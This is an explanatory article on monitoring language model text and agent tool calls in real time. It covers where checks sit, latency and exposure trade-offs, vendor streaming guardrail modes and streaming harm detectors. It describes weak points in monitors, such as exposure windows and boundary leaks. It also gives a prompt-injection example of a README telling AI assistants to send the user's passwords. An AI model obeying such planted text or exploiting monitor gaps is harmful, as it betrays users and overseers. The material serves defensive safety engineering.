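# Monitoring language model text and tool calls in real time, before they reach users

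## How model output reaches a user and where a check can sit

A real-time monitor is software that inspects a language model's output as the model produces it. It can stop a sentence before a user reads it, or an action, such as a payment, before it happens. Companies put monitors around chatbots and coding agents because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. "Monitor" here means the whole system, and "detector" means the part that scores a piece of output. The detector may be a set of rules, a small trained classifier or a second language model.

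Every monitor takes time to run and can inspect only what passes the point where it sits. The easiest way to find the possible points is to follow one request through the system.

### From prompt to screen

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the application combines it with the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation to form a prompt, then sends the prompt to a server that runs the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software translates the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. A token usually stands for a word or a piece of one. The model produces new tokens, which software translates back into text.

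The new tokens come one at a time. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) gives the rule in a line:

$$x_{i+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

The model computes a probability distribution $p_\theta$ from all the tokens so far, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and draws the next token, $x_{i+1}$, at random from it. It then adds that token to the sequence and repeats the computation. A monitor that checks a response partway through has only the prefix, the part generated so far, because the rest does not exist yet. Some models write working notes before they answer, and the notes may hint at what is coming, but the answer is still generated token by token.

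By default, OpenAI's servers generate the entire output and then send it in one piece, according to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*. A server can instead stream the output, sending each bit of text as soon as the model has generated it. In an example from Bolin, the server sends the answer "forty-two!" as two events, "forty-" and "two!", and a further event marks the response as complete. The user interface adds each bit to the screen as it arrives.

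Applications stream model output because people dislike waiting. The usual measure of this wait is time to first token, the delay between a request and the first piece of the response. *Stream Smarter and Safer*, NVIDIA's guide to its NeMo Guardrails software, notes that streaming greatly shortens this delay but leaves the pace of later tokens about the same. The full response finishes no sooner, but the user can start reading while the rest is generated.

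Developers first built moderation tools to judge complete responses, so the verdicts come too late when a service streams text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the service must either show text immediately and expose users to harmful output before it can withdraw it, or wait for the verdict and delay every reply. OpenAI still returns its moderation scores for a streamed response only after the full output is available.

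### One step of an agent

An agent is a model that can act as well as write. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as a web search or a shell command. The model only writes the request, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the function and returns the result.

In Bolin's walk-through, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model's first response contains a request for the shell tool to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may then request another tool call, and this loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes an ordinary message, such as "I added a diagram", which ends the turn.

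In this loop, the agent changes the user's files before it sends its final message. That message is the least important part of what the agent produced, and a monitor that reads only messages would miss the file changes.

The other consequence is that a tool result, which a stranger may have written, becomes part of the model's next prompt. If the README contains a line telling AI assistants to send the user's passwords to some address, the model receives that line along with the user's real request and may act on it. Hiding instructions in material a model reads, in order to redirect it from the user's task, is called prompt injection.

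### Five places for a check

The prompt is the most comfortable place. The text is complete before generation starts, whereas a check on streamed output has to judge partial text, a difference that *Predict, Don't React* (2026) takes as its starting point. But the prompt is an unreliable guide to the answer. Li and colleagues assembled about 29,000 prompts with their responses, and of the 18,768 responses to harmful prompts, 6,091 were benign. A monitor that blocked on the prompt alone would have thrown all of those away. There were also 160 harmful responses to prompts without harmful intent. (The proportions say little about ordinary traffic, because the researchers used a model without safety training to generate more harmful examples.)

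A check can also sit inside the model. The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce each token, and a small classifier called an activation probe can read them during generation. Using a probe requires access to the running model, so mostly model providers and those who run open models on their own machines can do it. A company that uses a provider's model over the internet normally receives text but not activations.

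The next place for a check is on the outgoing text, as it travels from the server to the screen. Most people would think of putting a monitor here, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input and output checks as the most common kinds.

A tool call passes from the model to the harness, and a check can sit between them. Streaming causes less trouble here than it does with text. The call also arrives in fragments, but the harness can't run a partial call anyway, so waiting for the rest adds little delay. The engine in NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* streams text to the user as it arrives, collects the fragments of the call, and checks the assembled call once the stream is complete. Text checks can't replace this check, and in the same engine a response that consists only of tool calls skips the text checks.

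The last place for a check is the tool result on its way back to the model, which is the natural place to look for prompt injection. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* puts a "Tool Result Judge" here for that purpose. NVIDIA's check at the same point is much narrower. It confirms that the result answers a call the model made and has a valid format, but it does not examine the content for safety. Two products can therefore both advertise a check on tool results when only one would detect the bad line in the README.

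These five places are enough to describe most designs, though vendors divide the route differently. NVIDIA, for instance, treats documents fetched from a database as a separate stage.

### What a verdict can still prevent

Where a check sits determines what it can inspect, and how useful its verdict is depends on what the check can still prevent when the verdict arrives.

An inline check must pass before the user sees the output or the action runs, so it can prevent any harm from the output or action it holds, but it adds delay. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default for Amazon's Bedrock service, where it is called synchronous mode. The service holds back one or more chunks of the response, scans them and then releases them. A chunk is a group of tokens, or a sentence, that a monitor checks and releases together. OpenAI's *Safety checks*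 describes a selective version, in which OpenAI may hold a user's stream until additional checks pass if it suspects that the user is violating its policies. If the checks fail, the user sees none of the response.

An asynchronous check runs while the output is already on display. In AWS's asynchronous mode, the service sends chunks to the user immediately and blocks later chunks if the scan finds a problem. The exposure window is the output the user could read before the block. AWS's guardrails can mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, only in synchronous mode, which makes sense because masking a number is no use once it is on the screen.

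Stopping a response late also creates work for the application developer. In its fastest setting, NVIDIA's software sends an error message after text that may already have reached the user, and leaves the application to handle this. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a similar situation for its Claude models. When a classifier intervenes mid-stream, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal" and can still contain the partial text. The developer then has to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or the refusals continue.

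Batch review inspects stored outputs after delivery, so it can't stop those outputs, but it can affect what happens next. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to record and trace what agents do, likewise distinguishes checks before execution, which can block an unauthorized action, from tracing afterward, which serves audit and diagnosis. A verdict that arrives after delivery can also count against an account. OpenAI classifies requests by risk, warns organizations that repeatedly reach high levels, and cuts off their access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

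Product names don't reliably show where a check sits. OpenAI uses "inline moderation" for scores that come with a generated response. An application can use these scores for an inline check, as defined above, if it waits for them before showing any of the response. If it streams the text, the scores arrive after the user has received all of it.

### Why actions are harder than text

A harmful response that is stopped partway can do only part of its harm. In the data that Li and colleagues collected, harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the responses, so a monitor that cut a harmful answer at the midpoint would on average keep about half of them from the reader. Word counts are a crude measure of harm, and these labels are cruder than most because a model marked the harmful sentences and the researchers then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. Someone's home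 address does all its harm in one line, but an asynchronous check that stops a long set of dangerous instructions after the second step still prevents some harm.

A check on a tool call usually has to finish before the call runs. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a gate for tool calls, gives payments, bookings and changes to customer records as examples, and argues that later reasoning cannot repair a mistake that has reached the outside world. A check that finishes even one second after the harness sends an email is too late to stop it.

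Some actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or program responsible has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A deleted file fails the first condition unless someone kept a copy, and even then, restoring the old version can wipe out a colleague's later edits. An email fails the third condition once it arrives.

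Strictly speaking, showing text to a user is irreversible, because withdrawing a message only removes it from view and the user may have already read it. But there is usually more text to come, and the monitor can still stop that part.

One way to make an agent's actions easier to check is to delay the point at which they become irreversible. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes changes to local files in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It releases both only after it has checked the task as a whole. Chen and colleagues observe that early checks can block an effect before it does damage, while later ones have more of the agent's behaviour to go on but may come too late. The outbox lets the system use some of that later evidence before an email goes out, but it delays the email. It presumably helps less when the agent needs a reply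 to that email before it can continue.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Most detectors return a score, often between 0 and 1, and the monitor acts when the score reaches a threshold. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. Take 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful, and a monitor with the following (invented) results:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
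| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor lets through, here 2 of 20, or 10%. Recall is one minus that rate, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

Even with these numbers, 49 of the 67 flagged outputs (nearly three in four) are harmless, because harmless outputs are so much more common than harmful ones. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal can also trigger a false alarm if it discusses the harmful content the model declines to provide.

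Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 10 of the harmless outputs but catches only 14 of the harmful ones. The false-positive rate drops to about 1% and the false-negative rate rises to 30%. Li and colleagues, who call the two rates "false alarm" and "missing alarm", give their streaming detector a second setting, the number of harmful tokens it must find before it ends the response. They let the service provider choose this number because a false alarm cuts off an innocent user's answer mid-sentence, and how many false alarms are tolerable depends on the harm the monitor is meant to prevent.

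## How much text to hold back before showing it

A monitor on outgoing text can hold back the whole response, hold it back one chunk at a time, or show text immediately and check it in the background. The first two are inline checks and the third is asynchronous. A builder can estimate how much delay each option adds for the user before writing any code, because the delay depends on only a few numbers.

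### How long the user waits

Suppose the model generates $v$ tokens a second, the full response is $N$ tokens long, a chunk is $c$ tokens and one check takes $g$ seconds. If the monitor holds the whole response, the first text appears at

$$T_{\text{whole}} = \text{TTFT} + \frac{N}{v} + g$$

where TTFT is the time to first token. If the monitor holds one chunk at a time, only the first chunk has to fill before the first check:

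$$T_{\text{chunk}} = \text{TTFT} + \frac{c}{v} + g$$

If the application shows text at once, the first text appears at the time to first token, with nothing added.

Suppose a model generates a 600-token answer (about 450 words) at 60 tokens a second, and each check takes 0.15 seconds. If the system holds back the whole answer until it has been checked, the user sees the first text about 10 seconds after the model generates its first token (600/60 + 0.15 = 10.15). Checking and releasing the answer in 50-token chunks shortens that wait to about 1 second (50/60 + 0.15 = 0.98).

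Chunking changes when the user can start reading but not when the last word arrives, because the model writes the next chunk while the detector checks the previous one. Later chunks rarely keep the user waiting. Most adults read about four words a second, so the first 50 tokens take around nine seconds to read, and by then nearly all of the answer has arrived.

Holding the whole response still makes sense for short replies. A 30-token reply takes half a second to generate, so showing it in pieces saves little time, and holding it lets the detector check the complete text. It also makes sense when the recipient is another program that can't use a partial response.

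The chunk formula assumes that the checks keep up with the model. If the monitor runs one check at a time, each has to finish before the next chunk is full, which means

$$g \le \frac{c}{v}$$

In the example, the monitor has 0.83 seconds for each check and uses 0.15. A large monitor model that needs a full second per check would fall about 0.17 seconds further behind with every chunk, and the end of the answer would arrive nearly 3 seconds late. The builder would then need chunks of at least 60 tokens, or enough hardware to run several checks at once.

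Check times vary a lot. Microsoft tells customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, to expect roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point where they place a guardrail. The streaming detectors timed in *Predict, Don't React* took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. That range runs from about a quarter to nearly all of the time that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, takes to generate one token. A detector that fast can run after every token ($c = 1$) and hardly delay the text.

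### What the user can read before a stop

If the application shows text as soon as it exists, the worst case is a harmful passage that begins with the first token of a chunk. The chunk has to fill before the check starts, which puts $c$ tokens on the screen, and the model keeps writing during the check. The exposure window, in tokens, is therefore up to

$$c + vg$$

In the example, that is 50 + 60 × 0.15 = 59 tokens, or two or three sentences. If a harmful passage begins at the very end of a chunk, the user sees only about 10 tokens of it.

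In the worst case, harmful text stays on the screen for $c/v + g$, or 0.98 seconds. An inline check prevents this but delays the first text by the same amount.

Most people would read only four or five words of the 59 tokens if the application removed them after a second. That is enough to reveal a name or a phone number, and a program that stores everything it receives would keep all 59 tokens. The figure of 59 also assumes that the detector flags the harmful text on the first check that includes it. A detector that needs one more chunk exposes another 50 tokens.

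The table below gives the results for other chunk sizes, with the same model and check time. The last column is the amount of text the detector has to read if it rereads the response from the beginning at every check.

| Chunk size (tokens) | Checks | First text after first token, if held | Tokens exposed at worst, if shown at once | Tokens the detector reads |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 60 | 0.3 s | 19 | 18,300 |
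| 25 | 24 | 0.6 s | 34 | 7,500 |
| 50 | 12 | 1.0 s | 59 | 3,900 |
| 200 | 3 | 3.5 s | 209 | 1,200 |
| 600 | 1 | 10.2 s | 600 | 600 |

Small chunks seem to reduce both delay and exposure, but they take more compute to check, and each additional check can raise a false alarm.

### Reading the same text again

A detector usually needs the earlier text to make sense of a new chunk, and the simplest way to provide it is to send the whole prefix every time. In the worked example the detector reads 50 tokens at the first check, 100 at the second and 600 at the twelfth, for a total of 3,900. The general formula is

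$$\frac{N(N + c)}{2c}$$

so halving the chunk size nearly doubles the reading. Many detectors also read the user's prompt, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens would add 12,000 more over the twelve checks.

A detector can avoid most of this by storing its intermediate results, known as cached state, for the text it has already read. Each check then processes only the new tokens, and the total for the response falls back to 600. This works for detectors that read only from left to right, as most language models do. Older classifiers such as BERT read in both directions, so a new word changes the results for all the earlier ones and the detector has to start over. Cached state also takes up memory until the response ends, and an outside moderation service that accepts one text per request may offer no way to keep it between requests.

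The alternative that takes less compute is to send the detector each new chunk with only the last few tokens of the previous one. With chunks of 50 tokens and 20 tokens of context, the detector reads 820 tokens over the whole answer. But it has no record of earlier text, so it may miss a set of instructions that is harmful only when read as a whole.

### When a violation crosses a boundary

A detector needs some context from the previous chunk because a violation can span two chunks. Suppose one chunk ends with "She lives at 14" and the next begins with "Elm Street". Neither chunk alone gives the full address, so a detector that reads them separately may pass both.

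NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, part of the current documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes how overlapping chunks let the detector see a short passage whole even if it spans two chunks. The software puts the last 50 tokens of each 200-token chunk in front of the next one. The detector first checks tokens 1 to 200, then tokens 151 to 400, while the user receives each token only once. Any passage of up to 51 tokens therefore appears whole in at least one check.

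The overlap helps the detector recognise a violation that spans two chunks, but by the time the second check fails, the user already has the first chunk, including "She lives at 14". According to NVIDIA's documentation, the user never sees blocked content with inline checks, but that is true only of the chunk that failed.

In this example the leaked half is harmless, but half of a long passage might not be. A monitor could close the gap by holding back the last 20 tokens or so of each approved chunk until the next check passes. Users would see the first text just as soon, but less of it.

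Larger chunks make it less likely that a violation will be split between two of them. NVIDIA's earlier guide to streaming recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need a lot of context, such as detecting invented facts. It describes 128 tokens as a faster setting that may miss violations split between chunks.

### Sentences as chunks

A fixed chunk size often cuts the text in the middle of a phrase. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use sentences instead in *SentGuard*. They argue that a single token carries too little meaning to judge and that a verdict on the full response comes too late.

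Their monitor, also called SentGuard, runs one sentence behind the model. While the model writes its third sentence into a hidden buffer, the detector reads the user's question and the first two sentences, and the screen shows only the first. If the verdict is safe, the second sentence appears. If it is unsafe, the monitor can stop the response before the user sees that sentence. The verdict can also be "uncertain", and the operator decides whether that stops the response or the monitor just keeps checking.

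The detector is a language model with 4 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained it first on complete conversations, then on responses cut off at the end of a sentence, with extra examples from around the point where a response first becomes unsafe.

The delay estimates come from replaying test responses at fixed speeds, not from a live service. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. When the model paused for each verdict, the checks added 576 milliseconds in total. When the model kept writing during the checks, they added only 36 milliseconds at speeds between 20 and 160 tokens a second, because only the final check ran after the model had finished writing.

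At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a ten-token chunk in 31 milliseconds. The checks take longer than this interval, $c/v$, so the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. That is still small, but it would grow with the length of the response.

These delays apply to the end of the response. There is also a delay at the start while the first sentence fills the buffer, which takes half a second for ten tokens at the slowest speed. Ten tokens is short for an English sentence. Yu and colleagues split the text at punctuation marks, so some of their "sentences" are presumably list items or headings. Punctuation is a poor way to divide code and tables, so a monitor that relies on it should also have a maximum chunk size. Otherwise, it may hold back a hundred lines of code until it reaches a full stop.

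Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, most of them at the first. It also raised at least one false alarm in 7.41% of safe responses, with rates ranging from about 4.5% to 15.2% across the test sets. Cutting off 7% of harmless answers partway would be far too many for an ordinary chatbot, but safety test sets contain much more borderline material than ordinary traffic does.

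Qwen3Guard-Stream, a detector that gives a verdict on every token, did worse on the same five sets. On average it caught about 70% of the unsafe responses within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of about 9%. The two detectors were trained differently, so the use of sentences doesn't account for the whole difference. When Yu and colleagues left out the training on cut-off responses, the share of unsafe responses that SentGuard caught within two sentences on one test set, WildGuardTest, dropped from 89% to 61%. Much of its advantage seems to come from this training, which a detector that checks fixed chunks could also be given.

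The reasons for holding back text one sentence at a time are therefore mostly practical. Doing so cuts fewer phrases in half, and the user receives text that reads properly even if the response stops there.

Checking during generation also saves some of the computation used to write harmful text. On average, SentGuard reached its first unsafe verdict after 5% to 27% of the response, depending on the test set, which saved 64 to 451 tokens per stopped response. A service where nearly all responses are harmless will save very little this way.

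### What commercial services offer

The large vendors offer the same basic choices but start from different defaults.

By default, NeMo Guardrails checks the complete response before showing it to the user, which is the safest arrangement. If the developer turns on streaming with output checks, the default settings are chunks of 200 tokens, 50 tokens of context, and `stream_first`, which sends each chunk to the user before checking it.

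According to NVIDIA's current documentation, the software waits for a full chunk of text even in `stream_first` mode, sends it to the user, and then runs the check. NVIDIA's earlier guide says the user gets every token as soon as the model writes it, as the setting's name suggests. At 60 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes 3.3 seconds to fill. If the software does wait for the full chunk, showing the text first would save only the 0.15 seconds of the check and expose the user to up to 200 unchecked tokens. Because the two descriptions conflict, anyone who uses the setting should measure how long the first text takes to appear on their own system.

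NVIDIA also suggests two other configurations. The low-latency one uses chunks of 50 tokens with 20 of context and still shows text before checking it. The safety one uses chunks of 300 tokens with 75 of context and checks each chunk before releasing it. At 60 tokens a second, the safety configuration would show nothing for about 5 seconds after the model generates its first token. A developer could also use small chunks and check them before release, which is probably a better starting point for an ordinary chatbot.

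Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails hold and check each chunk by default before releasing it. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026) lists `sync` and `async` as the values of `streamProcessingMode`, the setting that controls this. AWS's guide to the two modes doesn't give a chunk size, so developers have to measure the delay rather than calculate it.

Developers can control the chunk size by placing a gateway between the model and the service that checks its text. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway that collects a chosen number of tokens from the model, for example 50, before sending them to Amazon's service for a check. By default, this gateway checks only the model's input, so a developer who wants to monitor the output also has to change that setting.

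Microsoft's Azure service also holds text by default. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit for building AI applications, treats text that arrives slowly and "in big chunks" as a fault, and relays users' advice to switch to Azure's Asynchronous Filter. Switching makes the text flow smoothly but gives up the inline check. If the bursts are the only complaint, the application can keep the check and release each approved chunk a few words at a time.

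According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the Asynchronous Filter is guaranteed to send a stop signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. In English that is around 250 tokens, roughly four times the exposure in the worked example. In one of Microsoft's sample exchanges, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The filter recognises protected material and ends the response, but the application has already received nearly 1,000 characters of the flagged text. Microsoft warns that its copyright commitment to customers might not cover text flagged this late.

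Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. That seems right, provided the application can remove text it has already shown.

The Asynchronous Filter also reports how far it has checked, as a character position called `check_offset`. Developers could build their own inline check by holding back all text after that position. Users might then wait a long time, because the filter can run up to 1,000 characters behind.

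### Speech

There is a strong case for inline checks in voice assistants, because an application can't take back speech the way it can remove text from a screen. The checks add little delay in one common design, where the model writes text and separate software turns it into speech. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so a 50-token chunk takes about 15 seconds to say, while the model needs less than a second to write the next one. After the first chunk, a monitor has plenty of time to check the text before the speech software receives it.

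A second of silence is more awkward in a conversation than on a screen, so it helps to keep the first chunk short. With a first chunk of 10 tokens, the added silence in the worked example is about 0.3 seconds. The monitor can use longer chunks for the rest of the answer, since the voice is still speaking the beginning.

If a voice assistant starts speaking immediately and checks its text as it goes, how much unchecked speech the user hears depends on how fast the voice talks, provided the application can cancel audio that is waiting to play. The voice speaks two or three words in the 0.98 seconds before the first verdict. The application cannot take back audio it has already sent over an ordinary phone line, for instance.

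The sentence method is harder to apply to models that produce audio directly. Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard only on text, and they note that harmful content in audio may build up continuously, without clear sentence boundaries, so a monitor would need other ways to divide it. The monitor could check a transcript of the audio, but transcription adds to the check time $g$ and leaves out tone of voice, which may be the only difference between a threat and a joke.

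## Detectors that judge unfinished text

Any check that runs before a response is complete needs a detector that can judge a prefix. Suppose a user who can't sleep asks a chatbot for help, and the model has written this much of its answer:

> The quickest way to stop your neighbour's dog barking is to give it

The sentence could continue with "something to chew" or with "two of your sleeping pills". No detector can determine which, because the model hasn't sampled the next token yet. A few tokens later, the continuation is easy to classify. Some prefixes are plainly harmless, some are already harmful and many are undecided like this one, but most detectors have to score them all on the same scale. Training such a detector largely means deciding what score an undecided prefix should get.

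### Why training on complete responses is not enough

The simplest approach is to take a detector trained on complete responses and run it on each prefix as if the prefix were complete. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Li and colleagues trained several detectors on complete responses from FineHarm, their collection of about 29,000 labelled responses, and tested each on both complete responses and prefixes.

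They report the results as F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for harmless ones. A detector built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had a macro F1 of 92.75 out of 100 on complete responses and 78.60 on prefixes. Three smaller detectors scored 3 to 10 points lower on prefixes than on complete responses.

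The 7-billion-parameter detector was less accurate on prefixes than on whole responses because it raised more false alarms. It caught more of the harmful responses (98.4%), but the share of harmless responses it flagged rose from 6.7% to 36.8%.

One reason is that a detector that runs after every token has hundreds of chances to be wrong. If it had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each token, it would flag 45% of harmless 600-token responses. The real figure would be lower, because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together. Li and colleagues had already allowed for the repeated chances of error by letting each detector wait for up to ten flagged tokens before it flagged a response, but the false alarms remained.

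The other reason is that the detector has never seen text that stops mid-sentence. Training it on responses cut short, as in SentGuard, helps with this but doesn't settle which label the dog sentence should get.

### A label for every token

Li and colleagues trained their own detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, on text with a label on each token. To find the harmful words, they first tried comparing how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and under the same model without that training. They also tried asking a capable model to pick out the words. Neither method gave sensible labels, so they used the crude rule mentioned earlier, which labels every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful.

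Under this rule, "dog" and "barking" count as harmful if the sentence ends with sleeping pills and as harmless if it ends with a chew toy. The same prefix therefore appears in training with opposite labels, and the detector can at best learn how often such a sentence turns out to be harmful. Crude token labels thus train it to make a kind of forecast, even though no one designed them for that.

During training, the monitor has two scorers. One gives each token a score, using the prompt and the text so far. The other scores the complete response. A penalty then ties the two together:

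$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - h + h\,m)$$

Here $h$ is the score for the complete response and $m$ is the highest score of any token in it. If the response scores 0.9 and its highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. This trains the token scorer to give a high score to at least one token in every harmful response. The penalty is zero when $h$ is zero, so false alarms in harmless responses must be discouraged through the token labels. After training, the developers discard the scorer for complete responses and run only the token scorer.

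The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, had a macro F1 of 97.45 on prefixes. It flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. Without the penalty, its macro F1 dropped to 96.13, and that of a version with 1.5 billion parameters dropped from 97.91 to 92.53.

The test was probably easier than real traffic, because filtering presumably removed many of the doubtful cases. Li and colleagues used votes from three moderation services to label the newly generated responses as harmful or not, then kept only those whose overall label agreed with a model's labels for the individual sentences. This process reduced the set from about 43,600 responses to 29,100.

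Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, also gives a verdict on every token, but its labels mark a boundary. According to *Predict, Don't React*, a pipeline of sampled continuations and a judge finds the earliest token at which the response has become unsafe. The tokens before it get the label "safe", and that token and all later ones get "unsafe" or "controversial". The dog sentence would be safe up to "two of your" and unsafe from "sleeping pills". A strict setting treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose setting lets it through.

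### Scoring a prefix by its likely endings

*Predict, Don't React* introduces a detector called StreamGuard, which makes the forecast explicit. Its training target for a prefix is the average harmfulness of the ways the text might continue:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}\left(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix, and $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ is one of $M$ sampled continuations, or rollouts. The symbol $\|$ denotes concatenation, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a judge that scores the completed response between 0 and 1.

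To build the targets, the researchers cut a response from a public safety dataset at some token and had four open models each write four continuations. A Qwen3Guard model that reads complete responses scored all 16, and the average score became the target. If 4 of the 16 continuations of the dog sentence recommended pills, and Qwen3Guard scored those 1 and the others 0, the target would be 0.25. If the user had asked how to hurt the dog, 14 might be harmful and the target would be 0.88. Only the last token of a response uses the label of the full original response as its target.

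StreamGuard samples no continuations when it runs. It reads the prefix once, produces a score, and by default treats anything above 0.5 as unsafe.

Producing rollouts takes a lot of computation. The main version has a target for each of the first 64 tokens of a long response, which takes 1,024 continuations for those tokens alone. A version trained on only the first token and every eighth one after it did equally well in the tests, so most of that work seems unnecessary. Each target is attached to a piece of text rather than a token number, so developers can reuse the targets for a detector with a different vocabulary. Boundary labels like Qwen3Guard-Stream's are harder to reuse because they give a position in one particular sequence of tokens.

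### Learning from response labels alone

Two other detectors use only labels for complete responses, which are much easier to collect.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, attach a small network to the model that is writing the response. At each token it reads the model's internal state and updates a running memory of the evidence of harm:

$$s'_t = (1 - z_t)\, s_{t-1} + z_t\, \hat{s}_t$$

The old memory is $s_{t-1}$, the new evidence is $\hat{s}_t$, and $z_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the memory the new evidence replaces. Strong evidence replaces more of the memory, while an ambiguous token leaves it mostly unchanged. A further step pushes the memory in the direction it has just moved, to anticipate rising risk. At run time this step adds only 1/2048 of the latest change, so it can't contribute much to Kelp's forecasting ability.

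The response label doesn't show when the harm began, so the training method treats the first ten tokens as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the response. For the tokens in between, it penalises any change in the score, with an extra penalty if the score falls. The score should therefore stay low unless harm appears, in which case it should rise once and remain high.

A detector that judges complete responses well can still be poor at deciding when to interrupt them. Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp on responses by Qwen3-8B, an open model, to prompts from a safety dataset called WildGuard. Kelp had an F1 of 84.6 when only the final token's score counted and 83.3 when any token could trigger a stop. When they trained the same network on the final label alone, the first figure barely changed but the second fell to 50.9.

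The assumption about the first ten tokens trains the detector not to flag a response that opens with someone's home address. For most text the assumption does no harm, since the dog prefix is only a little longer than ten tokens.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors trained on complete responses already contain the information needed to judge partial ones. It extracts that information with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as violence.

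Their method runs Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, which normally judges complete text, over a sample of safe and unsafe responses, and records the highest value that each feature reaches in each response. It then ranks the features by how well they separate the two groups:

$$s_j = \frac{a_j - b_j}{p_j + q_j}$$

Here $a_j$ and $b_j$ are feature $j$'s averages in the unsafe and safe responses, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are its standard deviations in the same two groups. A feature scores high if it is reliably stronger in unsafe responses. The method keeps about 32 of the highest-scoring features. At run time it multiplies each one's current value by its score $s_j$, adds the results and stops the response if the total passes a threshold.

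Fang and colleagues call this "training-free" because developers can use an autoencoder that someone else has published, but they describe training one for their main experiments. A team without a suitable public autoencoder would also have to train one.

NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses. The best streaming detector that Fang and colleagues compared it with, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, averaged 77.0. The lead comes from one set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 63.7. NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind on BeaverTails and 0.2 ahead on Aegis2.0. No other detector in the comparison scored above 64 on SafeRLHF, so the result probably reflects something particular to that dataset and needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

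### Early, on time and late

A streaming detector that flags a harmful response at its last word is nearly useless, but the F1 score still counts the detection as fully correct. *Predict, Don't React* therefore also reports when each detector stops the response. It uses 813 responses from QwenGuardTest, a test set from the Qwen team, with labels marking the sentence where the unsafe content begins. A stop by the end of that sentence counts as an on-time intervention, a later stop counts as late, and a response that the detector never flags counts as a miss.

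| Detector | On time | Late | Missed | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 97.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 95.9 |
| StreamGuard trained on the mildest rollout | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 95.5 |

The experiment in the bottom row scored each prefix by its least harmful continuation instead of the average. The resulting detector has almost the same F1 as Qwen3Guard-Stream but stops on time about 7 points less often. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because all 813 responses are unsafe, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall, which counts late stops as successes.

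StreamGuard stopped about 22 more responses on time than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream because it missed fewer. When they stopped a response, the two were late about equally often. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream did better than the larger version, stopping 91.0% of responses on time and missing 6.3%, so StreamGuard's lead over it is even smaller.

The test has two serious limits. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one, so the results provide little evidence about how detectors handle harm that emerges halfway through a long answer. Because every response is unsafe and an early stop counts as on time, a detector that flagged the first two tokens of everything would also get a perfect score. The on-time rate is therefore informative only alongside a false-positive rate from another test.

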